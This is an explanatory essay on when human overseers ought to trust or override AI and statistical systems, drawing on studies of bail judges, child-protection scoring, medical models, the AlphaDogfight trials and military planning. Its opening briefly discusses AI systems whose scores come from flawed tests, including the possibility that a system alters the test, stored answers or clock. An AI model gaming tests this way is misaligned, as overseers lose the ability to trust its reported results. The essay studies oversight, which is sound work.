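The more surprising a score is, the more likely it is to come from a flaw in the test. Suppose a system writes 10,000 programs. One is really 100 times faster than the original, and 20 others only appear to be because the test is flawed. A program that scores as 100 times faster then has about a 5% chance of being genuine. If 500 programs are really 10% faster and the flaw makes another 20 look 10% faster, a program that scores as 10% faster has about a 96% chance of being genuine. These figures are invented, but real improvements usually become rarer as they get larger, while a broken test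 can produce a huge score as easily as a small one.

An overseer faced with a remarkable score should therefore inspect the test before studying the solution. The failures above suggest some things to try:

- Submit an empty or obviously wrong answer and see whether it passes.
- Find out whether the system could change the test, the stored answers or the clock.
- Ask someone else to write a second test, and don't let the system optimise against it.
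- Compare the score with any known physical or mathematical limit.

If the score holds up, it becomes much stronger evidence. If it doesn't, the test was faulty, but some of the solutions may still be good, so the overseer needs to score them again with a better test.

### When only an experiment or time can tell

No program can certify that a new drug works or that a forecast for next year is right. People often ask experts to rate such outputs before the results are known, but ratings are a poor substitute for a test.

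In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 6,749 scientists to rate AI-written hypotheses based on the scientists' own recent papers. The scientists rated hypotheses that resembled their own as less novel but more likely to be true, and were more willing to adopt them. Nobody tested the hypotheses experimentally, so the similar ones may really have been better. But an overseer who used these ratings to choose what to test would tend to discard the surprising ones. AI judges were no replacement for the scientists, since the correlation between their ratings never exceeded 0.35.

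Another shortcut is to have a model generate ideas from older papers and check whether they appear in later ones. Liu and colleagues had a model generate 3,000 research ideas from papers published in 2025, and found 407 that appeared in later work but not in the earlier papers they compared. This method avoids years of waiting, but it works only if the model hasn't already seen the later papers. It also can't be used to judge an idea that nobody has pursued, and publication doesn't show that an idea is true.

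Eventually someone has to run a trial, and testing in stages keeps the cost down. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 proposals work. A full trial costs 100 units and always gives the right answer. A laboratory test costs 1 unit and passes 90% of the proposals that work and 10% of those that don't.

| | Full trial of everything | Laboratory test first |
|---|---|---|
| Full trials | 1,000 | 108 |
| Total cost | 100,000 | 11,800 |
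| Working proposals found | 10 | 9 |

The laboratory test saves 88% of the cost and loses one working proposal. The loss can be much worse for insights, meaning proposals that work for unfamiliar reasons, because a cheap test often relies on what people already understand, such as how the disease behaves in mice. Such a test might, for example, discard 60% of the insights.

Trials also need enough cases to reveal rare failures. In the earlier illustration, 1% of all cases were errors in unfamiliar situations. A trial of 100 cases has a 37% chance of containing none of these errors (0.99¹⁰⁰). Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 cases, or about 3,000 if the errors are ten times rarer. A trial of any size may never reveal them if it includes only familiar situations.

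Waiting for results can also do harm. Suppose an AI system proposes a new way to set drug doses, with a 70% chance of preventing 100 deaths a year and a 30% chance of causing 200. Adopting it everywhere would prevent 10 deaths on average in the first year, while trying it on a tenth of patients would prevent one. If either approach would show by the end of the year whether the method works, the trial would lead to nine more deaths on average that year, but it would limit the worst outcome to 20 deaths instead of 200.

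If the method has a 60% chance of working, adopting it everywhere would cause 20 deaths on average in the first year, compared with two in the trial, so the trial is better on both counts. At a two-thirds chance, the two options have the same average outcome. The comparison assumes that the hospitals can reverse the change and that a tenth of the patients is enough to give a clear result. A smaller trial exposes fewer people to harm but takes longer to show whether there is any.

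## How have human overrides turned out where the truth became known?

Researchers have followed up some human overrides in child protection, the courts and medicine to see whether they were right. Sometimes the people who overrode the system had private information, meaning a relevant fact that the system lacked, and sometimes they only felt that its answer was wrong.

### The broken leg

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas. He imagined a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema, and an observer who knows the man has just broken his leg. The observer should override the formula.

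A fact that the formula doesn't use and that almost settles the question by itself is enough for the observer to correct the formula, even if they are no better at predicting who goes to the cinema. Someone who reached a different conclusion from the man's age and habits would have no such advantage, because the formula already uses those facts.

Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust later warned that clinicians "apparently identify too many 'exceptions'" of this kind (quoted in CogSci Summaries), which makes them less accurate overall than if they had relied on the formula alone.

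An example with invented figures shows why. A formula predicts that 1,000 people will go to the cinema, and 800 of them do. Ten of the other 200 have broken a leg. If an observer overrides only those ten predictions, 810 are correct. Suppose the observer also overrides the predictions for 90 people who have a cold or a busy week, and 63 of them go anyway. This corrects 27 more predictions but spoils 63, which leaves 774 correct.

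The colds and busy weeks were relevant, because the people who had them were less likely than average to go. But these people still had a 70% chance of going, so the formula's prediction was more likely to be right than the override. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a fact justifies an override only when it makes the predicted outcome less likely than not.

The record of human judgement against formulas is poor. In his 1996 preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl cites a review of 136 studies from many fields. At most 5% of them favoured the clinician.

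In *The Value of Context*, Iakovlev and Liang (2024) studied the same problem mathematically. They compared a system that sees a large, fixed set of facts about everyone with a person who sees fewer facts but can ask about whatever seems relevant to each individual. For example, a doctor might learn that a dizzy patient is fasting.

If nobody knows beforehand which of the additional facts matter, or how, the expected benefit of choosing facts to suit the individual shrinks towards zero as the number of possible facts grows. With enough possible facts, someone who wants the most accurate assessment should therefore prefer the system. If the person sees 10% of the facts and the system 90%, as few as 14 facts can be enough.

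The conclusion can fail when people already know what a particular fact means, as everyone does with a broken leg. The theory is therefore a reason to override when a fact's effect is well understood, and a reason not to search a file for something unusual and guess what it implies.

### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

Staff at the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a statistical tool that scored each report from 1 to 20, using records of the family's contact with welfare, health and criminal justice services. One part of the tool estimated how likely each child was to be removed from home. If any child scored 18 or more on that part, the screen labelled the investigation "mandatory", but staff could still dismiss the report with a supervisor's approval.

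The county later discovered that a fault had corrupted some of the scores. Database queries had returned zeros in place of the recorded values, so a family's past contact with a service could count as no contact. Most scores were right or nearly right, but some were badly wrong.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores and compared them with those staff had seen. They studied 11,802 reports, excluding those the county had to investigate by law and those about families already under investigation.

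Staff did not investigate 43% of the reports that the screen labelled mandatory by mistake, compared with 34% of all the reports that it labelled mandatory. They were therefore only slightly better than chance at picking out the mistakes.

Staff did better when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. They investigated reports that should have had the mandatory label about as often when the displayed score was far too low as when the label appeared.

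Visits to the families support these decisions. Among the investigated reports in that middle range, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, and for only 15% of the others. This is better evidence than agreement with the corrected score, which only estimates the risk to a child.

Staff had information that the tool did not. They had heard the call, and they could see the correct history in the county's records where the tool had used a false zero. They also had experience of making these decisions without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this probably helped, but they studied past decisions and could not test each explanation separately.

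The staff may not have realised that the tool was faulty. It displayed only a score, without the facts behind it, and the researchers suggest that staff might have spotted the fault if they had seen those facts. Staff may have formed their own view of each report and given the score limited weight, which would have protected them from the fault even if nobody detected it.

Staff still took the tool into account, however. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the reports that would have deserved the mandatory label. Afterwards they investigated 71% of such reports, while still investigating about 45% of all reports.

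People sometimes catch errors in one direction more often than in the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations that contained human errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but were more likely to follow those that were too lenient for violent offences.

### Judges who overrode a risk score

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail. Many courts give the judge a score that estimates the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime.

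Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. A points system scored defendants on facts such as age and previous arrests, and recommended detaining the 16% with the highest risk of a new arrest. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of those to release.

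The outcomes of these overrides are hard to measure because nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. Judges also differ in how much risk they accept, so a judge who releases more people may see more of them reoffend, even if that judge is as good as other judges at telling who is dangerous.

The researchers therefore compared each judge with the score at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the 80% with the lowest scores had been released instead. The judge had detained some of those people, so their outcomes were unknown.

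To fill the gap, the researchers used the court's more or less random assignment of cases, which gave each judge a similar mix of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a particular score. The researchers plotted every judge's results for that group, then extended the trend to estimate what would happen if a judge released everyone in it.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the score and 10% did better. On average, defendants the judges released were 2.4 percentage points more likely to miss court or be arrested again than those the score would have released. The final version of the study, in the *Review of Economic Studies*, reports the same shares.

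They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than someone who released the same number of defendants at random. That estimate is much less certain than the 90%, with a standard error of 14 percentage points instead of 6. Releasing everyone might even have slightly lowered the rate of missed court dates and new arrests among those released, from 15.9% to an estimated 14.7%. But the 14.7% has a standard error of one percentage point, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

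### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the score about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar scores. The two groups were also similar in experience, political affiliation and whether they had a law degree. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

The researchers suspected that the difference lay in how judges used information missing from the score. For each group of judges, they built a model that used only the facts already in the score to predict whom those judges would release. The better judges outperformed their model, which suggests that they were adding something useful. The weaker judges did worse than their model, so they would have made fewer mistakes by applying their own usual rules consistently.

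*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes a similar result from an earlier bail study. A model trained to imitate the judges did better at preventing crime than the judges did. Such a model can do better than the people it imitates because it leaves out much of their inconsistency from case to case.

The mid-Atlantic judges usually made their decisions by reading a report, before they had spoken to the defendant. This let the researchers see much of the extra information available to them:

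- Weaker judges were less likely than better ones to release people who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither fact was a particularly good predictor of trouble.
- They were more likely to release people accused of violence against an adult, or people whom a court officer had flagged with an aggravating factor such as a threat to the community. Those facts did predict trouble.
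- In a survey, they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and money.

The weaker judges were also more easily swayed by irrelevant events. After they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial for something else, their release rate in unrelated cases fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts. The better judges showed no measurable change. Such a case gave judges information that the score lacked, but it was almost irrelevant to the next defendant.

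All the judges in this court could see facts that the score left out, so having private information did not guarantee a good override. The better judges seem to have known which facts mattered. This fits Meehl's warning, since a judge who doesn't know how little an out-of-state address predicts can mistake it for a broken leg.

The evidence about the better judges is weaker than the evidence that most judges did worse than the score. The researchers could not reliably rank individuals, so they put a judge in the better group if they estimated a less than 90% chance that the judge did worse than the score. That group probably includes some judges who did worse. But judges' performance in the first half of their cases helped predict their performance in the second, so the differences between them were not just luck.

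Better judges may also have influenced how defendants behaved, as well as predicting it. They were 12.8 percentage points more likely to require supervision before trial and 9.3 points more likely to impose conditions on drugs or alcohol. If supervision keeps people out of trouble, a judge who uses it will get better results with the same defendants. An overseer can sometimes add more by changing the action taken in response to a prediction than by disputing the prediction.

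### A trial in which the tool did worse

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, had results less favourable to the AI. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 hearings. In about half of them, chosen at random, the judge received a risk assessment and a recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the defendant on a promise to return.

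Judges who didn't see the recommendation disagreed with it in 30% of cases. Those who did see it disagreed in 24%, usually because they were more lenient. They rejected 48% of the recommendations for cash bail and 11% of those for release, close to the figures in the mid-Atlantic city.

The researchers counted two kinds of error: releasing without cash bail someone who then got into trouble, and requiring cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, but randomisation gives a way around this. Let *N* be the number of people in a group who would stay out of trouble if released without cash bail. The total number of errors is then

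*N* + (released and got into trouble) − (released and stayed out of trouble).

Suppose that, in 100 hearings without the tool, judges release 75 people and 20 of them get into trouble. Let *N* be the number of people in the 100 hearings who would stay out of trouble if released. The judges released 55 of them and wrongly detained the other *N* − 55. Adding the 20 who were wrongly released gives *N* − 35 errors. In another 100 hearings with the tool, judges release 72 people and 18 get into trouble, which gives *N* − 36 errors. Chance decides which hearings get the tool, so *N* should be about the same in both groups. The tool has therefore prevented about one error, even though nobody knows *N*.

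In the trial, seeing the tool's recommendation made no significant difference to the judges' error rate. Following the tool in every case would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judges, with or without its help. This difference was statistically clear for missed court dates and new violent crimes. Judges made the decision in every hearing, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how much worse following the tool would have been.

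This result need not contradict the finding that 90% of judges do worse than a score, because the two studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so they measured whether judges or the score ranked defendants by risk more accurately. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool's actual recommendations, which were harsher than the judges' decisions. In hearings where judges decided without the tool, it would have recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judges required it in 25%.

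Much of the tool's poor performance may therefore come from the threshold its designers set for cash bail, which required bail from too many people who would have stayed out of trouble. The judges could have been right to overrule the tool even if it ranked defendants as well as they did. The courts also used different tools, and a weaker ranking in Dane County may explain part of the result.

An overseer can thus make a good override without private information or a better prediction, by noticing that the system weighs the two kinds of mistake differently than the overseer does. The overseer can then adjust the threshold from the earlier calculations for every case, which is easier to do consistently than looking for exceptions one at a time.

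Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that judges often override risk tools, but that there is little evidence on when this improves decisions. They also report that the tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Overreliance does not seem to be the main problem there. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing tool declined over time.

### A false alarm that came early

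In medicine, an AI's answer that looks wrong today can turn out to contain a warning. *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram* (Attia, Kapa and colleagues, 2019) describes a neural network trained to detect a weakly pumping heart from an electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. The researchers checked the network's answers against ultrasound scans, which doctors normally use to diagnose the condition.

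The network flagged some patients whose scans were normal, results that count as false alarms by the usual standard. When the researchers followed patients with normal scans, those the network had flagged were about four times as likely to develop a weak heart later as those it had not.

A doctor would have had an excellent reason to dismiss the warning, because the network had only the tracing, while the doctor also had the scan, a more direct test of how well the heart was pumping. The doctor would have been right about the heart that day, but dismissing the warning would still have been a mistake. The network had probably detected early signs of disease, although it may also have responded to something else that tends to precede it.

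The override goes wrong here because the doctor may read too much into a normal scan. The scan is a good reason not to treat someone for a weak heart today, but not a good reason to cancel next year's check. An overseer can reject the action an AI's output suggests and still keep the output on file.

Angelova and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI predictions improved radiologists' decisions on average only when the radiologists also received contextual information about the patient.

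### Why asthma appeared to protect people

In another medical case, a model made a surprising error that doctors could explain. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project that used hospital records to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home and admit the others. One model produced readable rules, including one that lowered a patient's predicted risk of death if they had a history of asthma.

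The rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die matched the hospital records, though it looked absurd because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Doctors knew that the hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and that this treatment lowered their death rate below that of other patients. Using the rule to send such patients home would have denied them that care.

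The doctors' private information concerned how the records had come about, so it affected every prediction for a patient with asthma, not just one. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because the patients with asthma in those records had also received intensive care. The prediction was accurate while doctors treated patients as before, but following it would have changed the treatment.

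The project's most accurate model was a neural network, whose rules nobody could read. The team decided not to use it on patients because it had learned from the same records and might have picked up the same pattern, along with others that no one had noticed. The doctors could recognise this error only because it appeared as a readable rule in another model. If they had seen only a low risk figure for one patient with asthma, they might have attributed it to the patient's age or test results.

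### A missing fact or a feeling of wrongness

The cases differ in what people knew and in how much it helped.

| Case | What people knew that the system did not | What happened, or would have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Child-protection reports | What the caller said, and the correct records | Staff followed wrong scores less often, especially scores that were too low |
| Bail, mid-Atlantic city | Other details about the defendant | About 10% of judges did better than the score and 90% did worse |
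| Bail, Dane County | Not measured | Judges made fewer errors than the tool would have |
| Heart tracings | The result of that day's scan | Dismissing the alarm was right about that day but would have lost a warning |
| Pneumonia and asthma | Why the asthma patients had survived | Rejecting the rule avoided a dangerous policy |

In the asthma case, the clearest success, the doctors could say exactly what the model was missing. The child-protection staff also had correct facts where the algorithm had wrong ones, although the study can't show that these facts caused each override. Judges in the mid-Atlantic court had many additional details but often misjudged their importance, and most of them did worse than the score.

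None of these studies recorded whether an output first struck people as wrong, so we can't tell from them how often that feeling is useful by itself. It can still be a good reason to look further. The asthma rule probably looked wrong to doctors before they worked out why, and the explanation then gave them grounds to reject it.

In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) reanalysed an experiment in which ordinary people with little or no private information estimated a defendant's risk, saw an algorithm's estimate, and could then revise their own. In 36% of cases, the person's first estimate was closer to the truth than the algorithm's. Seeing the algorithm's estimate made the person's answer worse in about a third of those cases.

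People may not have known when they were right, since either of two guesses at an uncertain outcome will sometimes be closer by luck. Noti and Chen therefore trained a second program to decide when to show the algorithm's estimate, based on the case and the person's first answer. In a new experiment with 1,096 people, it made the right choice 74% of the time.

| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | People's score | Algorithm's score on the same cases |
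|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 0.805 |
| Always, after making their own estimate | 0.770 | 0.802 |
| When the second program expected it to help | 0.781 | 0.801 |
| Only when it really was closer to the truth | 0.825 | 0.803 |

A perfect score is 1. People did better than the algorithm only in the last row, where the researchers used the known outcome to decide when to show the estimate, which nobody could do in practice. People and the algorithm together could have beaten the algorithm alone, but without the answers, neither the people nor the second program could identify enough of the right cases to do so.

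None of the tools in this section was superhuman in the way that chess programs are. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that most risk tools that courts use rely on old statistical methods and a few recorded facts. They cite a review of six pretrial tools, which gave a higher score to someone who got into trouble than to someone who didn't between 64% and 73% of the time. Guessing would do so 50% of the time. The heart-tracing network came closest to superhuman, because doctors can't normally see a weak heart in a tracing, but it was less reliable than a scan.

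The judges therefore did poorly even against a weak algorithm. When Angelova and colleagues compared them with a more sophisticated algorithm that used the same facts, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95%.

As AI systems improve, a fact the system lacked keeps more of its value to an overseer than a vague feeling that the answer is wrong. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time, and an overseer learns a fact that is 100 times as likely to turn up when the answer is wrong as when it is right. The chance that this answer is right falls to about 4%. For a system that is right 99% of the time, the same fact lowers the chance to about 50%. A feeling that is only twice as common when the answer is wrong would lower it from 80% to 67% for the weaker system, but only from 99% to 98% for the stronger one.

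The calculation assumes that the system has not already taken the fact into account. A more capable system might infer a broken leg from a hospital bill or a cancelled football game. Before overriding it, the overseer should check whether the system received the fact or something that reveals it.

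## What should an overseer do when there is no time to check?

An overseer who suspects that a system lacks an important fact may need several minutes to confirm it, but in air combat there may be less than a second. The overseer then needs a rule, chosen in advance, that gives tolerable results whether the output is an insight or an error. A contest between an AI program and a fighter pilot shows how hard it can be to tell insight from error, even afterward.

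### An attack that pilots avoid

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams had built programs to fly simulated F-16s in close-range, one-on-one fights using only the nose gun. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then faced an experienced F-16 instructor, call sign Banger, who flew in a virtual-reality headset. The program won all five fights, and Banger never fired a shot, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

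Heron's program turned straight towards its opponent at the start of each fight. It fired as the two aircraft closed head-on, then swerved away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Human pilots usually try to get behind an opponent. The Center reports that in training they must normally stay at least 500 feet apart and may not face each other directly. The limit prevents accidents, and in combat it also helps protect pilots from flying into the debris of an aircraft they have just destroyed.

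An instructor who applied those rules to Heron's program would have stopped its main tactic. Yet the program had scored 213 kills for 16 losses against other programs. Banger had watched those earlier fights and tried to evade the attack. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) reports that this prolonged the last fight but did not change the result.

Five wins over one pilot are a small sample. A program that won only 55% of its fights would still win five in a row about 5% of the time. GTRI, the Georgia Tech institute that entered a rival program, also points out that fighter pilots don't usually train in virtual reality.

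### Insight or product of the simulation?

In *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, defence analyst Scharre (2023) treats the head-on attack as a real advantage. Scharre stresses that the system learned the tactic without anyone programming it. One fighter pilot described its split-second shots as "almost impossible" for people.

Others were more cautious. According to Aviation Today (2020), Justin Mock, an Air Force weapons school graduate who co-hosted the broadcast, called the program's aiming "superhuman" but warned that the simulation was far from real F-16 training. The program always had *perfect state information*, the exact position and movement of both aircraft, which is never available in real combat. DeMay and colleagues, who ran the contest, also call this unrealistic. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), programme manager Daniel Javorsek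 restricted his praise to "this limited environment", and Fortune (2020) quotes him saying that pilots never trust simulation alone.

The organisers designed Banger's headset to show the same information that the program received. But a person has to read a display and react, while a program can use exact figures at once. Benjamin Bell, an engineer at Heron, said in a live question-and-answer session quoted by Aviation Today that for this tactic the program had to keep its opponent inside a one-degree cone for the next three seconds. If the cone is one degree across, it is about 52 feet wide at a range of 3,000 feet, so an error of 30 feet in the opponent's estimated position could spoil the shot.

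The dispute is easier to assess if we consider each part of the tactic separately. The steady, rapid aim could carry over to a real aircraft with good enough sensors. Risking a collision could make sense for an aircraft with nobody aboard, if its owner can afford to lose it. Debris would still be dangerous, and a program can't learn to avoid it in a simulator that leaves it out. That flaw would be a milder version of the one in the simulators that rewarded fatal aircraft landings.

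An overseer should therefore ask which reasons for the training rule still apply. Heron's attack may have been an insight for a drone with excellent sensors and a serious error for a crewed jet with ordinary ones.

### What real aircraft have shown

In September 2023 an AI program flew a modified F-16, the X-62A, against an aircraft with a human pilot. People aboard the X-62A could take control if necessary, according to GZERO Media's *The military jet that acts alone*. The European's *US Air Force Reveals First AI vs Human Dogfight* reports that the two aircraft flew nose to nose and came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. DARPA declined to say which aircraft won.

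The European quotes Bill Gray, the chief test pilot at the Air Force's test pilot school, describing dogfighting as a way to start testing AI in the air. In May 2024 the Secretary of the Air Force rode in an AI-piloted F-16, according to Johns Hopkins APL, which ran the 2020 contest.

The 2023 flights showed that a program could manoeuvre a real fighter near another one, which partly answers the objection that the contest was only a simulation. They did not settle whether Heron's tactic works, because the aircraft stayed 2,000 feet apart, too far to test whether a program could fire accurately and swerve away at 100 feet. No result was published, so outsiders can't tell how well the AI fought.

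The flights also show roughly how much time an overseer would have. If the aircraft closed on each other at 1,200 miles per hour, they would have covered the last 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds and the last 500 feet in 0.3 seconds. Someone who waited to see whether a head-on attack was going wrong would be too late to stop it.

### Would a commander veto a brilliant plan?

Military planners usually have more time than pilots, but the extra time may not help them understand a surprising plan. In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, the philosopher Simpson considers an AI system that recommends plans to a commander. Simpson argues that much of the system's value would lie in "unpredictable brilliance", meaning plans that people would not have chosen and may not recognise as good.

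Suppose the system recommends sending a tank into a town, where commanders normally send soldiers on foot because tanks are vulnerable there. The system may have calculated that the town has almost no enemy infantry and that a fast tank can reach the far side before the enemy finishes its defences around a bridge. The commander may see only a plan that breaks a well-known rule. Simpson writes that rejecting the plan would be easy to defend afterwards but would give up the chance of a decisive advantage.

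The kind of oversight some officers have asked for naturally leads to the veto. In Breaking Defense (2019), Brigadier General David Kumashiro of the US Air Force wanted a person to look at an algorithm's results and ask, "does this make sense?" AlphaGo's move 37 would have failed that test when it was played. Scharre likewise expects militaries to trust an AI's quick reflexes more readily than a long-term plan they can't follow.

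The main reply is that move 37 came from a program with an enormous amount of relevant practice, while war offers few realistic trials. Suppose a military tests a system in exercises, and its surprising plans succeed four times out of four. A system with a success rate of only 47% would produce that record about one time in 20. Even if the record were 20 out of 20, a system with an 86% success rate would match it about as often. Both figures assume that the exercises resemble a real war.

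Simpson accepts much of this reply. Training together would give a commander some idea of when to trust the system, but exercises are not fought against the real enemy, who will also change tactics in response. The attackers that beat KataGo show that an opponent can defeat a strong program by searching for situations it misjudges. CSIS, a Washington think tank, has published a warning that AI judgements tend to get worse where data are sparse or manipulated. For nuclear war, such a system would have to rely on simulations.

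Scharre gives the example of OpenAI's program for the computer game Dota 2, which won 99.4% of more than 7,000 online games. But the researchers had to modify it whenever the game's developer added new characters, items or maps. In one match the audience picked a poor set of characters for the program, and it kept using its familiar tactics although they no longer suited the team. Scharre thinks such brittleness would be a major handicap in war, and recommends more experiments and wargames to learn where AI systems are strong and weak.

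Simpson nevertheless concludes that once commanders have confirmed that a system suits the situation, they can do little but accept its plans. Most of the responsibility would then move to the people who tested and approved the system. He says commanders have a duty to comply if the system's plan will serve their aims better "and this is known within their military". His argument depends mostly on the military having that knowledge. It could come close for simulated dogfights, which it can repeat thousands of times, but it would struggle to know this about the plan for a whole campaign, where Simpson expects some of the largest advantages.

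### Rules that don't require a verdict

An overseer can follow some rules without deciding whether the output is right. These rules limit the harm from an error but also reduce the benefit of an insight.

To compare them, suppose a surprising recommendation has a 70% chance of being an insight. Following it gains 10 if it is an insight and loses 40 if it is an error, while doing nothing neither gains nor loses anything. These figures and the others in the table are invented.

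| Rule | Average result if it is an insight | Average result if it is an error | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the recommendation | +10 | −40 | −5.0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Choose a reversible version | +8 | −5 | +4.1 |
| Override under conditions fixed in advance | +8 | −8 | +3.2 |
| Use the system only in tested conditions | +5 | −4 | +2.3 |
| Act in stages, if an opponent can't respond | +10 | −4 | +5.8 |
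| Act in stages, if an opponent responds | +4 | −4 | +1.6 |
| Require a checkable reason | +6 | −4 | +3.0 |

In this example, all the more careful rules do better than either following the recommendation or doing nothing. Different figures would change the ranking of these rules, so the ranking matters less than how each rule loses part of the gain.

**An overseer can choose a reversible version of the recommendation.** For example, a commander might move troops towards a town without entering it. The table uses an assumed gain of 8 instead of 10, because this approach is slower, and an assumed loss of 5 for turning back. With these figures, the reversible version is better than either following the recommendation fully or doing nothing when the chance of an insight is between about 38% and 95%, so the overseer needs only a rough estimate of that chance.

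When the output is an insight, following the rule delays its use, which could forfeit the whole advantage if the opportunity is brief. The rule also depends on noticing an error while it is still possible to turn back. In AlphaGo's loss to Lee, its estimate of its chance of winning fell too late for that.

**An overseer should decide in advance when to override the AI**, for example if a sensor fails or two instruments disagree. The table is based on the assumption that the chosen conditions stop 80% of errors but also 20% of insights. Deciding early saves time and makes the decision less likely to depend on something irrelevant, like the unrelated violent case that made the bail judges stricter.

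People may base the conditions on past experience and so rule out whatever nobody has done before. The 500-foot limit would have ruled out Heron's attack, and the convention against high shoulder hits would have ruled out move 37. Conditions about the system's inputs are less likely to do this, because a broken sensor is as much a reason to doubt an ordinary output as a strange one.

**An overseer can limit the system to tested conditions.** For example, Dota 2 players could have stopped using OpenAI's program after each update until someone had retested it. The table is based on the assumption that half of the insights, but only a tenth of the errors, arise in tested conditions.

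Under this rule, the overseer loses the system's insights in new situations, where people may have few good ideas of their own. The rule is also hard to apply, because a situation can look new to the overseer even though the system has learned from similar ones elsewhere, as with the rainfall in Dubai. In war, an enemy who learns the limits can move the fight outside them.

The overseer can **act in stages**, committing a little at first and continuing if that goes well. In the table, the first stage puts a tenth of the total at risk, so an error loses 4 instead of 40. An insight still brings the full gain of 10 if nobody can respond to the first stage. If an opponent sees the first stage and prepares, the remaining stages gain an assumed 3 instead of 9, for a total of 4.

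Staging therefore has the fewest drawbacks when there is no opponent or when secrecy doesn't matter. DARPA developed AI pilots in stages, planning to move from simulations to small drones and then to full-size aircraft. Aviation Today reports that General James Holmes, then head of the Air Force's Air Combat Command, said he would first try AI dogfighting in the squadrons that play the enemy in training. He expected AI to offer options to people before it took full control of an aircraft.

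**An overseer should require a checkable reason for irreversible acts.** The table's figures are based on the assumption that 60% of insights and 10% of errors come with a reason that passes a check. In Simpson's example, the tank plan depends on the claims that the town has few enemy infantry and that the defences beyond it are unfinished. Scouts might be able to confirm both, even if the commander can't judge the plan as a whole.

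This approach means losing every insight whose reason nobody can state or test in time, as with move 37. Simpson would object that commanders must not sacrifice success, or their soldiers' lives, for a "softer" value such as being able to explain a decision. That is a good objection when the system is well established as superior. Otherwise, confirming the facts behind a plan also gives evidence about whether it will succeed.

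Overseers can apply different rules to different parts of a task. The Institute for National Strategic Studies, part of the US National Defense University, has published a proposal to give AI more freedom to gather and sort intelligence, while people evaluate and approve the choice of targets and the use of weapons.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

The example assumed that doing nothing is safe. That is often roughly true when the decision is whether to attack, because a force that holds its fire can usually attack later, but it is false when a missile is approaching.

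Simpson describes the Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends ships from missiles at ranges of 1.5 to 5.5 km. An operator can either approve its fire or watch while it engages targets by itself. A missile at 300 metres a second would cross that band in about 13 seconds, and one at 1,000 metres a second in four. An operator who asks for a reason or chooses a smaller first step may lose the ship.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that an approaching object is a missile and a 30% chance that it is harmless. A missile that gets through does 40 units of harm, firing at a harmless object does 5, and firing always stops a missile. Holding fire then does 28 units of harm on average, while firing does 1.5. But if the 30% is instead the chance that the object is an airliner, and shooting it down would do 200 units of harm, firing does 60 on average and holding fire is better.

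The safe default can therefore differ between the open sea during a war and a busy civilian air route. Four seconds is too short for the operator to work out which default applies, so a commander can decide before the operator's shift begins.

A default that protects one ship may still be dangerous if both sides use it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre compares fast military systems with automated trading, which has caused sudden market crashes. He asks whether interactions between military systems could escalate into a "flash war" that people struggle to control. If one side speeds up its decisions, the other is under pressure to do the same, which leaves people even less time to check them.

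Simpson also imagines a faster defence that has to hit 1,000 drones in five seconds and fires only while an operator holds down a button. That leaves five milliseconds for each target. The operator formally authorises every shot but can't judge any of them, and Simpson argues that holding that person liable for the mistakes would be exploitative.

### What the rules require

Policy on military AI often distinguishes between a person *in the loop*, who must approve an action, and one *on the loop*, who watches the system and can intervene. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomous weapons, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It has a separate category for systems that an operator supervises and can stop.

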